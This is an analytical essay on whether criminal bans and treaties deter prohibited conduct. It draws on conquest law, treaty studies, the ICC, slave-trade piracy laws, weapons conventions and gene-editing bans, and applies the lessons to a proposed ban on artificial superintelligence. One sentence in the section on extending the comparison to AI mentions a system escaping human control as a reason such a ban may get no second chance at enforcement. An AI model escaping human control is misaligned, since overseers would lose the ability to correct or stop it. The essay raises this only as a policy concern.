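The authors' mechanism is the refusal to recognise conquests, which does not depend on punishing anyone. Under what they call the Old World Order, war was a legal way to right wrongs. *The Rise and Fall of Euro-American Inter-State War*, part of a review essay by the historian Nicholas Mulder, explains that international law let battle settle who was right, and the winner took the spoils. If a king conquered a province, other states accepted that it was his. Once states had outlawed war, they had grounds to treat the province as stolen property. In January 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise Japan's gains in China, which had been made by breaking the pact.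 The League's members also refused to recognise the state Japan had set up in Manchuria.

In the deterrence model, non-recognition reduces b, the gain from the offence, rather than increasing the expected punishment. A conqueror whose title nobody accepts may struggle to sell the land's oil, borrow against the land or sign treaties about it. States can withhold recognition without fighting, which matters because they have also given up the right to enforce the law by force. Hathaway and Shapiro regard this restriction as essential to understanding the modern order, according to the abstract in Legal History Blog's *Hathaway & Shapiro on How Kellogg-Briand Transformed International Law* (2019).

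Non-recognition sometimes mattered in the long run. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and in 1991 the three countries regained independence as the same states rather than as new ones. But their independence was restored only after half a century and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Elsewhere, governments abandoned non-recognition when it became inconvenient. Britain recognised Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in 1938, hoping to keep Mussolini from allying with Hitler. Most states refused to recognise Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, but this did not stop Russia from launching a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

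### Whether conquest really declined

Random variation can make a peaceful period look like progress. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made this argument about very large wars. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he found an average of two such wars per century over the past five centuries, or a 2% chance of one in any year. If that chance never changed, the probability of 70 years without one would be 0.98^70, or about 24%, so the long peace among the great powers since 1945 could easily be luck.

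Luck is a much worse explanation for the decline in conquest, because conquests used to be far more common than great wars. At the old rate of one every ten months, there would have been about 84 conquests in 70 years. There were about 17, or one every four years. Conquests tend to come in clusters, so this is only a rough test, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

The decline may be more in the size of conquests than in states' willingness to take land. Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, collected data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 for his book *Taking Territory*. According to the Dickey Center's summary of his findings, *Dan Altman* (2026), large conquests became rarer after 1945 but small seizures continued. Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Now they more often seize a small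 area quickly and hope the victim won't fight to get it back, a strategy known as the fait accompli. Sometimes they miscalculate, and a war follows.

Tanisha Fazal found that the elimination of whole states by force was common before 1945 and nearly stopped afterwards. Her work supports the idea of a norm against conquest, but she also found that powerful states turned to replacing foreign governments when they could no longer annex the countries themselves. Altman and Fazal both describe states that gave up the most conspicuous form of aggression and found smaller or less direct ways to get some of what they wanted. AI companies might respond similarly to a ban that applies above a threshold, by training many systems just below it.

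### Other explanations for the decline

Mulder thinks Hathaway and Shapiro date the decline in conquest too late. In *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, another part of his essay, he uses their own data to show that empires took nearly 9 million square kilometres in the 1880s and over 7 million in the 1890s, after which the total fell sharply. Between March 1921 and April 1928, before anyone signed the pact, he found only two seizures of territory by force worldwide. Together they covered about 2,850 square kilometres, and one was an uninhabited reef in the Pacific. The average rate for 1816 to 1928 would have produced eight or nine conquests in those seven years.

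This is a serious problem for a theory that makes 1928 the turning point, although Mulder's starting date makes his case look stronger than it is. He starts in March 1921, when the war between Poland and Soviet Russia ended, and states often fight less after a great war. The large conquests of the 1930s show that the lull was not yet a lasting change, but they also count against the pact, since they came after it. A related objection, from History News Network, is that the conquerors of that period gave back their gains only because they lost the Second World War.

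Several other causes could have produced the later decline:

- **Nuclear weapons.** After 1945, a great power that attacked another risked destruction. This helps to explain peace between the superpowers, but not why conquest also became rare between countries that had no nuclear weapons and no ally who would use them.
- **Trade.** A country that can buy raw materials has less reason to conquer the land that produces them. Mulder argues that conquest returned in the 1930s because world trade had collapsed. But trade was also booming before 1914, and it did not prevent the First World War.
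- **American power.** The United States came out of the Second World War with alliances and bases around the world, and a general interest in stable borders. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council declared the annexation void, but Iraq left only after an American-led coalition drove it out.
- **Changed attitudes.** Mueller, a political scientist who has long argued that war is going out of fashion, says that opponents of war between states were a derided minority before 1914 and a clear majority within half a decade. If so, the pact may have been a result of this change rather than its cause.

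Times Higher Education's *The Internationalists and Their Plan to Outlaw War* adds decolonisation and the growth in the number of states. That growth could distort the headline figure for each state's risk of conquest. If the number of states doubles and the number of conquests stays the same, each state's risk halves even if conquerors behave as before. The number of conquests doesn't have this problem, and it also fell, by nearly 80%.

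### What one historical series can show

Nearly every state joined the pact, so historians have no group of similar countries that kept the old rules and cannot tell what would have happened without the treaty. They can only compare dates and look for signs that the proposed cause influenced what governments said and did. The dates fit 1945 better than 1928 as the turning point, but too many things changed in 1945 for anyone to separate their effects. The record of what governments said and did supports Hathaway and Shapiro better than the dates do. Stimson cited the pact when he refused to recognise Japan's gains, and other governments have relied on the same idea ever since.

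Outlawing war plausibly contributed to the decline of large conquests, over decades and with a great deal of help from military power. How much it contributed is unknown.

The evidence for the criminal label is weaker still. States used the word "crime" in 1924 and 1927, but the text that Hathaway and Shapiro credit did not contain it. International prosecutions for aggression ended in 1949, and conquest stayed rare for the next seven decades, although leaders had little reason to fear a trial. If law made the difference, it did so mainly by changing what a conqueror could keep.

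### How far the comparison extends to AI

A few people decide whether a country goes to war, and the same is true of training the largest AI models, so in both cases one determined person can defeat a law. The stakes are also high enough that a leader may accept a serious personal risk.

Powerful states would probably exempt themselves again. Britain and the United States did so in 1928, and all five permanent members of the Security Council were safe from the Kampala amendment. Mulder adds that the 1928 pact suited the Western empires because it protected the land they had conquered. A ban that froze AI at its present level would suit whichever country was ahead, and the others might see it as a trick. The United States and China could each want a treaty that bound the other but allowed its own military laboratories to keep working.

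A breach is much harder to detect with AI than with war. When an army crosses a border, other states know within hours, and the victim has good reason to publicise the attack. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but their images don't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A forbidden training run also has no particular victim who would complain. The Stimson approach depends on other states knowing that a breach has happened, so applying it to AI would require inspections, which the 1928 pact did not need.

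Non-recognition might still reduce the reward for building ASI. Other countries could refuse to buy the system's services, to protect its patents or to let its owner raise money in their markets. These refusals would hurt a company that wanted customers, but they would do little to an owner who expected the system to give her overwhelming power, because she would not need anyone's recognition.

Conquered land can also be given back. Borders returned to roughly where they had been after Japan lost Manchuria and Iraq left Kuwait. Nobody can return a model once its developers have copied it to other countries, and nobody could hand over a system that had escaped human control. The rule against conquest survived the 1930s because states had another chance to enforce it after 1945, but they might not get another chance to enforce a ban on ASI.

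## Statistical studies of treaties and international courts

Fewer states have joined later treaties and courts than joined the 1928 pact against war, so researchers can more easily check whether countries that accepted a prohibition behave better than countries that refused it. But governments choose whether to join, and those that do might have behaved better anyway.

### Whether treaties constrain or screen

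*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) explains a problem with research on treaties by comparing it to a drug study in which people choose whether to take the drug. If mainly sick people took it, the drug could look useless even if it worked. With treaties the bias usually runs the other way, and a treaty appears to work because the states that join are the ones that would have complied anyway. This is called a screening effect.

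She tested the idea on a treaty unrelated to crime, the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund. Under Article VIII, governments promise not to restrict ordinary foreign payments, such as payments for imports. The data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Article VIII signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for non-signatories. Beth Simmons, a political scientist, had estimated in 2000 that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, after allowing for differences between the countries' economies.

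Much of the improvement came before countries signed. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before they signed. The IMF encouraged this pattern by usually urging countries to sign only after they had reduced or removed their restrictions.

Von Stein also suspected that some governments were more committed to open markets, which would make them both more likely to sign and less likely to impose restrictions. Nobody can measure that commitment directly, so she used economic data to predict which governments would sign. Those that were keener to sign than the data predicted also imposed fewer restrictions than expected. After she corrected for this difference in commitment, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had almost no effect after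 that.

In reply, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argued in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign because it means to comply, and then avoid imposing restrictions in a crisis because it has staked its reputation on the promise. It may also have improved its policies beforehand so that it could sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the improvement.

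They also disputed von Stein's statistics. When they reran her model without its correction for selection, the estimated effect one year after a country's last restriction rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the gap between her result and Simmons's therefore came from other modelling choices, especially how each model accounted for the passage of time. They then paired countries that signed with similar countries that did not, and found that signing reduced restrictions by 24.2 points in the following year.

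The margin of error on that last figure runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points. Simmons and Hopkins could find good matches for at most 47 of 66 signatories, and matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences. The treaty probably did restrain some governments, but given these limits, von Stein's doubts remain quite plausible.

Screening would be severe in a treaty against superintelligence, because most countries have no company that could build it. If 60 of these countries ratified the treaty and none broke it, the treaty would have a perfect compliance record without having stopped anyone. To learn whether it worked, researchers would need to study members that wanted to build superintelligence and could have.

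### Treaties against torture

Investors can see when a government breaks its promise to the IMF, whereas torture usually happens in secret and does no direct harm to other states. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) examined genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly four decades. She controlled for influences such as wars, economic development and democracy.

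Countries that had ratified human rights treaties generally had better records than countries that had not, but the advantage disappeared once Hathaway allowed for other differences between them. She found no treaty whose members reliably behaved better than expected, and members of several treaties seemed to behave worse. Among full democracies, however, ratification was associated with better practices. The Convention against Torture is the most relevant treaty for criminal labels because it requires members to make torture a crime. In a later article, Hathaway wrote that its members' torture practices were, on average, nearly indistinguishable from those of other countries.

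Her explanation was that a government that ratifies a treaty expresses a position as well as accepting an obligation. If other countries reward the position and nobody checks whether the government complies, it can ratify to relieve pressure for reform and then change nothing. A government under pressure over AI could do the same by signing an ASI ban that had no inspectors.

Hathaway did not claim that treaties cause abuse. Governments with bad records may be more inclined to ratify, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified. The political scientist Christopher Fariss studied a related problem, that human rights monitors have become stricter over time. The same conduct gets a worse score in later reports, when more countries have ratified. According to PoliSciData's *Treaty Ratification Boosts Human Rights*, a listing of his work, he found a positive relationship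 between ratification and compliance. His correction for stricter monitoring makes the apparent harm much less convincing, but it doesn't show that treaties improved conduct, because screening could also produce this relationship.

Anyone judging an AI treaty would face the same measurement problem. Inspectors in member countries would find more forbidden projects than journalists would find elsewhere, so members could look worse because their inspections worked.

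### Why torturers sign

Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, proposed that some dictatorships sign because they do not intend to comply. They studied 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996, of which 74 never signed. Regimes that later signed scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on common measures of torture than those that never did. The difference is moderate, but screening would usually produce the opposite pattern.

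The argument is that the convention exposes leaders who lose power to extradition and trial abroad, so signing it and continuing to torture is dangerous for anyone who might be overthrown. A regime that does so anyway shows its opponents how determined it is to stay in power, which discourages them, and they do less to bring it down. Hollyer and Rosendorff found that regimes that signed lasted longer than similar regimes that did not, and there were some signs that opposition activity fell. Torture also seemed to decline after signing, perhaps because the regimes had fewer active opponents to torture.

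James Vreeland had offered a simpler explanation. When a dictator tolerates opposition parties, some activists go further than he will accept, and he has them tortured. The same parties also press him to sign human rights treaties. When Vreeland controlled for these parties and other factors, the link between torture and signing was no longer statistically significant. Hollyer and Rosendorff replied that torture and opposition parties occur together so often that their effects are hard to separate in the data.

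Their finding about survival also has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. The regimes that will fight hardest to keep power may be the ones that sign, in which case they would have lasted longer even without the treaty. The signalling theory is clever, but the evidence for it is far from conclusive.

### Trials of former leaders

Studies of actual prosecutions test deterrence better than studies of treaty ratification, because ratifying a treaty does not itself put anyone on trial. In *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (2010), Kim and Sikkink collected data on domestic and international prosecutions in 100 countries that had gone through a political transition. They found that prosecutions after the transition led to better protection of human rights. Dancy and Sikkink describe the proposed mechanism as both deterrence and the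 communication of norms. A trial may frighten officials and also show them what society will no longer accept.

Kim and Sikkink (2012), in *How Do Human Rights Prosecutions Improve Human Rights after Transition?*, found that human rights improved after the broader process of prosecution as well as after convictions, and the link was especially strong for torture. This seems plausible, because a defendant who is eventually acquitted has still spent years paying lawyers and explaining himself in public. An AI executive might fear being prosecuted almost as much as being convicted, particularly if her investors left when she was charged.

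Trials may also influence people in other countries. The Journalist's Resource reports that countries that hold no trials appear to benefit if at least four of their neighbours do. *David Scheffer Reviews Kathryn Sikkink's "The Justice Cascade"* reports that Sikkink found that prosecutions during civil wars do not make the situation worse, although scholars had warned that trials would provoke more abuse.

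Selection is a problem here too. A new government can prosecute the old regime's generals only if they have become too weak to prevent it, and weak generals may be less able to commit abuses anyway. The sample also contains only countries where the old regime had already fallen, so it cannot show whether fear of trial kept other regimes in power.

### Leaders who cling to power

Escriba-Folch and Wright (2011), in *Another Follow-Up to Sikkink*, asked whether trials in neighbouring countries discourage dictators from giving up power. In a fuller study in 2015, they found that dictatorships dominated by one man were less likely to give way to democracy if their neighbours were prosecuting human rights abusers, but they found no such effect on other dictatorships. A personal ruler usually cannot keep enough influence after a transition to protect himself, whereas a ruling party or an army can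 often protect its members.

Hollyer and Rosendorff expected a similar effect from the torture convention, because a leader who faces trial after leaving office has more reason to use force to stay in power.

Trials deterred dictatorships from leaving power unless their members had some protection afterwards. This modestly supports offering lighter treatment to AI developers who abandon a forbidden project and report themselves, although a politician giving up office is not very similar to a company giving up a project.

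### The International Criminal Court and the killing of civilians

Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, made what they called the first systematic assessment of the court's deterrent effect on both governments and rebels. They distinguished prosecutorial deterrence, which comes from fear of trial and official punishment, from social deterrence, which comes from fear of informal consequences such as losing foreign aid or the support of one's own population. Social deterrence does not depend on a criminal sentence, so a declaratory offence might produce some of it.

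They studied 264 rebel groups and 101 countries that had had a civil war since 1945, covering the years 1989 to 2011. They counted the civilians whom governments or rebels had deliberately killed, using a dataset compiled from media reports. Their model controlled for the type of government, whether a civil war was under way, killings by the other side and several other factors.

For governments, the estimated effects were large. Governments that had ratified the court's treaty killed about 47% fewer civilians than similar governments outside the court. One more action a year by the prosecutor, such as opening an investigation or requesting a warrant, reduced killings by 43%. A step towards stronger domestic laws against international crimes, which Jo and Simmons measured on a four-point scale from no relevant statute to substantial reform, reduced killings by 39%.

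Social pressure seemed to work mainly in combination with the law. Each additional human rights organisation was associated with three to six fewer killings in countries that had ratified, but with almost no difference elsewhere. Similarly, governments that received more foreign aid killed fewer civilians if they had ratified, perhaps because they feared losing the money.

There are reasons to treat the headline figure with caution. By the time of the article, the court had indicted only a little over 35 people worldwide. In Becker's model, such a low probability of punishment should not cut killings almost in half, so either social deterrence caused most of the drop or the countries that ratified were already becoming less violent. Jo and Simmons tried to rule out the second explanation by matching similar countries and allowing for earlier trials, amnesties and truth commissions. They found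 similar results but accepted that matching could not fully solve the problem. The estimates also depend on a fairly small number of violent episodes, because governments killed civilians in only about a tenth of the country-years in the data.

The results for rebels were weaker, and Jo and Simmons (2017) corrected them after another researcher found duplicate observations in their data. The original article reported that ratification had no effect on rebels. In the corrected results, rebels killed about 70% more civilians where the government had ratified. An additional action by the prosecutor was associated with about 11% fewer killings by rebels, but this was only marginally significant. The error did not affect the findings for governments.

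Rebels who want their own state need foreign recognition, so social deterrence should work better on them. Jo and Simmons estimated that a well-disciplined separatist group would have killed 82 civilians after the court opened for every 100 it would have killed before. The difference was not statistically significant in either version of the study.

Individual cases suggest that some commanders take notice of the court. Vicente Castaño, a Colombian paramilitary leader, reportedly demobilised partly because he feared it. The M23 rebels in the Democratic Republic of the Congo seemed to commit fewer war crimes after the court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga in 2012. But M23 took up arms again in 2021, and UN investigators have since accused it of killing civilians.

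### The sceptics

Dancy (2024) divides scholars into those who think international criminal law partly deters atrocities, those who think it almost certainly does not, and those who fear it makes violence worse. The sceptics point out that most perpetrators will never be tried.

Jo and Simmons accuse some critics of inconsistency for arguing both that the court is too weak to frighten anyone and that it frightens leaders into fighting on. The two claims are compatible, because a court too weak to prevent a first crime can still discourage surrender. A commander who has not yet committed a crime may think that prosecutors will never notice him. Once the court has issued a warrant for him, he knows that he could go to prison if he loses the war.

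The UN Security Council created the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993, during the fighting. It did not prevent Bosnian Serb forces from murdering about 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica two years later. In *Deterring Wartime Atrocities* (2020), Jacqueline McAllister studied the tribunal's effect on the region's armed groups and concluded that such courts can deter only under demanding conditions. Prosecutors need enough outside support to do their job, the armed group must depend on people who care about human rights, and its leaders must firmly control their fighters.

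Her conditions resemble Jo and Simmons's statistical findings, although the two studies used very different methods. Both suggest that a court is best at restraining organised groups that need other people's approval, and has little effect on groups that don't need it.

### Recent warrants and departures

Jo and Simmons's data end in 2011, before the court pursued some of its most powerful suspects. In March 2023 its judges issued an arrest warrant for President Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. The warrant has not ended the war, but it has made travel awkward for him. He stayed away from a summit in South Africa in August 2023, though Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him when he visited in September 2024.

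As president, Rodrigo Duterte withdrew the Philippines from the International Criminal Court in 2019, after its prosecutor had begun examining killings in his war on drugs. Philippine police arrested him in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague. By then he was out of office and his family had fallen out with his successor. Anyone who relies on a friendly government for protection could lose it in the same way, including an AI executive whose project has the president's support.

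In September 2025 the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced that they were leaving the International Criminal Court. Their soldiers have repeatedly been accused of killing civilians. Such departures could create a screening effect in reverse. If the governments with the most to fear leave, the remaining members' average conduct will improve even if no government changes its behaviour.

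### What 224 evaluations found

A study of one court is weak evidence of how an AI treaty would work. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 evaluations of international treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones. They concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently succeeded. In other fields, including human rights, security and the environment, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve the results.

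This suggests that a declaration against ASI would achieve little without enforcement. However, most of the treaties in the review regulate states, and few create crimes for which individuals can go to prison. Von Stein's objection also applies to the finding about enforcement, because the governments that accept strong enforcement may be the ones that already planned to comply.

The success of trade treaties is probably easier to explain. Each side gains from the agreement, can usually see when the other breaks it, and can retaliate by raising tariffs. An ASI treaty could also allow retaliation, for instance by letting members cut off a violator's supply of advanced chips, but violations would be much harder to see than a tariff.

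### Warlords and AI executives

In these studies, governments respond most when they need something from people who care about the rule, or when a court at home or abroad might act. Self-reliant governments respond less. The United States and China are among the most self-reliant, so findings about aid-dependent countries are weak evidence of how either would treat an ASI ban. Jo and Simmons's result on domestic criminal law is more relevant, since either country could pass such a law for its own companies.

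In some ways an AI executive should be easier to deter than a rebel commander, who can hide in a forest for years. She needs investors, engineers and a steady supply of chips, so she can't train a frontier model from a forest hideout. Her home and savings are also probably in a country with working police.

When states created the ICC, nearly everyone already believed that massacring civilians was wrong, so human rights groups could use the new law to embarrass governments. But building a more capable AI model still brings praise and funding. Until that changes, a criminal label on ASI would be backed by much less social pressure and would depend more heavily on prosecutors.

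A 47% fall in killings would save many lives, but partial success would also be worth less for a ban on superintelligence, because a single company could defeat the ban.

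## Case histories of banned trades, weapons and research

Histories of particular bans can show who broke a rule and why they expected to get away with it, which averages over a hundred countries cannot. They are most useful where the label, the penalty and the enforcement did not go together. For decades, American slave traders could be hanged under a law that the courts hardly used. A Chinese scientist went to prison for creating gene-edited babies before China had made that a specific crime.

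### The slave trade as piracy

In May 1820 the U.S. Congress made slave trading piracy, punishable by death. The act applied to American citizens on any slave ship and to anyone serving on an American-owned one. A sailor was guilty of piracy if he seized Africans, or brought them on board, in order to enslave them. The act did not protect people who were already slaves under the laws of an American state.

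The slave trade went on for another forty years. For much of that time its American centre was New York rather than any Southern port, according to Navy Times' *Hell on the water* (2019). Harper's Weekly's *Execution of Gordon The Slave-Trader* (March 1862) reported that nobody had previously been punished under the act. It blamed officials who sympathised with the traders, and added that it seemed absurd to hang a man for doing at sea what half the country allowed on land. The act's severity probably made convictions harder too. Death was the only sentence it allowed, so a juror who thought a captain guilty but didn't want him to hang had a reason to acquit.

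Some slave traders broke the law partly to defy it. In 1858 William Corrie and Charles Lamar, two supporters of Southern secession, turned a racing yacht called the Wanderer into a slave ship. According to Christopher Klein at History.com, radicals like them wanted to reopen the slave trade and show that the federal government could not stop it. The ship landed about 400 captives in Georgia, and a Savannah jury acquitted the crewmen charged with piracy. A ban on ASI could also attract a few developers who would enjoy defying it.

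Nathaniel Gordon, a sea captain from Maine, was the only person the United States ever executed for slave trading. In August 1860 an American warship, the USS Mohican, stopped his ship off West Africa with 897 captives on board, according to Osborne's *Slave ship captain Nathaniel Gordon executed*. President James Buchanan had declared that he would never hang a slaver, and the US attorney in New York had no particular interest in such cases, HistoryNet reports. But Abraham Lincoln won the election that November, and his new US attorney, Edward Delafield Smith, was determined to end the trade. Lofquist's *Nathaniel Gordon* (2021) recounts that the first jury could not agree, a second convicted Gordon in November 1861, and Lincoln refused to pardon him. He was hanged in February 1862.

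As in Rodrigo Duterte's case, the people in office had changed by the time Gordon was executed. The wording of the act and its penalty had stayed the same for 41 years, so neither can explain why he died when earlier captains had gone free.

### Patrols, spies and treaties

Under international law any navy may seize a pirate, but Congress could not give foreign navies that power over American slavers by calling the slave trade piracy in an American statute. The United States also refused to let the Royal Navy search its ships in peacetime, and its own patrols were weak. American Heritage's *Patrolling Middle Passage* blames Southern influence for hampering them.

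Britain put far more effort into enforcement. *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (Martinez, 2008) cites an estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year from 1807 to 1867. In the 1840s, between a sixth and a quarter of the navy's ships took part. Britain also signed treaties that set up courts with judges from different countries, which heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people.

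The courts could confiscate slave ships but not imprison their crews. They worked by taking away the profit, much as the forfeiture rule in ControlAI's draft would, and they needed a navy to bring them the ships. Martinez concludes that neither force nor international law would have been enough alone. A later chapter, *International criminal law and the slave trade*, describes her view of the courts as optimistic, and she acknowledges that the courts' effect is hard to separate from economic and political changes.

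Better information also helped suppress the slave trade. In New York, the British consul paid a man named Sanchez to watch the slave traders and record the names, owners and departure dates of their ships. The historian John Harris credits him with ending 30 voyages and saving some 20,000 people from the Atlantic crossing. Sanchez's reports made it more likely that a warship would intercept the traders, while the penalty under American law, which was already death, stayed the same.

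Brazil is a cleaner comparison because it banned the slave trade long before it seriously enforced the ban. In an 1826 treaty with Britain, it agreed that slave trading by its subjects would count as piracy from 1830, and in 1831 it passed a law against importing slaves. Officials mostly ignored both, and traders landed more than half a million Africans over the next two decades. In 1850 British warships began seizing slavers inside Brazilian ports, and the Brazilian government passed a second law and enforced it. Arrivals fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to a few thousand in 1851. A yellow fever epidemic that many Brazilians blamed on slave ships may have contributed. The piracy label was already twenty years old, so it can't explain such a sudden drop.

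The slave trade bans covered only some countries, which was a problem throughout. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, points out that no country could end an international trade by itself, and merchants evaded the British and American bans by sailing under other flags. Moving an AI company's data centre to another country would be harder than changing a ship's flag.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

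The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes. Each member must "prohibit and prevent" such work on its territory but may decide how, and the convention does not call the work a crime. MIRI's draft treaty on ASI uses the same phrase. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

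The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its weapons programme anyway. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, on diseases that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause but had no right to visit the plant. Firm evidence about Biopreparat reached the West only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

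National criminal law could not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme. Britain made developing biological weapons punishable by life in prison in 1974, but the same law in the Soviet Union would not have deterred the scientists at Biopreparat, because they worked for the government that would have had to prosecute them. A criminal ban on ASI would likewise not deter scientists building it in a state's own military laboratory.

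The case also bears on whether a label can coordinate rivals who would both rather stop. President Richard Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so the United States was complying. But Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders believed this, the treaty failed to reassure them despite American compliance, and without inspections they had no good way to check.

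### Chemical weapons with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to accept inspections as well as pass penal laws. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and had destroyed all of them by July 2023, while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checked the work. This record is much better than the biological convention's, but some of it is due to states joining that were already willing to disarm. The United States, for example, had begun to destroy its stockpile before the treaty existed.

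Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It then handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which it would hardly have done without that threat. But it did not give up everything, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Inspectors had more difficulty finding hidden chemicals than destroying declared ones. The convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of another member, but none has ever done so.

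The penal laws required by the Chemical Weapons Convention deal with private offenders. Before the convention took effect, a Japanese cult called Aum Shinrikyo made sarin and killed more than 20 people with it in 1994 and 1995. No Japanese law specifically banned making the gas until parliament passed one in April 1995, a month after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway. The threat of prison would probably not have deterred people who were planning mass murder, but an earlier ban could have given the police grounds to raid their factory sooner. Criminalising steps towards artificial superintelligence could similarly allow the authorities to intervene earlier, even if it deterred no one.

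Prosecutors can also use criminal laws against people the drafters did not have in mind. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the door handle and car of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. Federal prosecutors charged her under the statute that implements the chemical weapons treaty. In 2014 the US Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it did not believe Congress had meant the statute to cover an ordinary local assault. The sponsors of the American AI bill could face similar arguments about how broadly its list of precursor traits applies.

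In 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540 to try to close the gaps between treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It requires all UN members, including those that never joined the treaties, to adopt and enforce laws that stop private groups from making or acquiring these weapons. The resolution sets no prison terms, and the committee that oversees it reviews governments' reports but cannot punish governments that do nothing. Many states have passed laws since then, which shows that the resolution influenced legislatures, but it is much harder to tell whether it stopped anyone from building a weapon.

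A resolution on ASI modelled on 1540 could oblige every country to criminalise private development, without waiting for each to ratify a treaty. The United States and China would both have to allow it. They might find this easier than giving up ASI themselves, because it would restrain companies but not governments' own projects.

### The imprisonment of He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines had banned implanting such embryos since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. According to a WIRED extract in Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*, the government charged him with "illegal medical practices". A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

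China then amended Article 336 of its criminal code to specifically cover implanting edited or cloned human embryos, as BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reported. The maximum sentence is now seven years. BioEdge suggested that this retrospective law justified He's imprisonment, but the court had already convicted him under the old offence.

He Jiankui announced the births of the gene-edited babies himself, so he probably did not expect to go to prison. Professional norms did not stop him either. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and none raised the alarm publicly. His punishment may have deterred others since, because it showed that a government could use a general law against an experiment that its legislators had not imagined. Even if no ban on ASI passes, prosecutors might similarly charge a developer with an offence such as fraud or endangering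 the public. An American court would be less flexible than a Chinese one about applying a general law in this way.

China has not treated every gene-editing scandal as a crime. After a child died in a gene-editing trial in Shanghai, the authorities dismissed two researchers and barred them from government science projects for five years, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial*. The November 2026 report mentions no prosecutions. The trial was meant to treat a patient rather than create a baby, so the cases differ, but the contrast suggests that scientists cannot easily predict from the harm alone whether they will be prosecuted.

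Japan moved from guidelines to criminal law without a scandal of its own. In July 2026 its parliament voted to make implanting a genome-edited embryo punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Basic research remains legal, but scientists must submit their plans and wait 60 days. UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing* notes that the earlier ban had no sanctions and that the new penalties start in July 2027. Nobody is known to have implanted an edited embryo in Japan under the old rules, so if nobody does so under the new ones, researchers will not be able to tell whether the penalty mattered.

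### Why nobody has cloned a baby

France gives human reproductive cloning one of the strongest criminal labels in the world. Since 2004 its penal code has listed it among "crimes against the human species", beside crimes against humanity, with a penalty of 30 years in prison, or life if an organised gang is responsible. No one has produced a confirmed human clone in France, but no one has in the United States either, where some states ban reproductive cloning and no federal law makes it a crime.

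Cloning is also very difficult. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 got one lamb from 277 attempts. In 2018, a Chinese team reported the first monkeys cloned by the same method. It had implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. A doctor who tried this with women could expect many miscarriages and probably some badly damaged children. Few people want a clone enough to accept that, and most who want a genetically related child have other ways to have one.

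The French penalty for cloning a baby may have deterred no one, because people already had so many other reasons not to do it. It could still deter people if the technique became safe and cheap.

The Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) counted 75 countries that prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none that explicitly permitted it. Older tools could cause large accidental changes to an embryo's DNA, even the loss of a whole chromosome. Hunt's *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026) describes work with base editing, a newer method that can change a single letter of DNA. Scientists told Hunt that serious obstacles remain.

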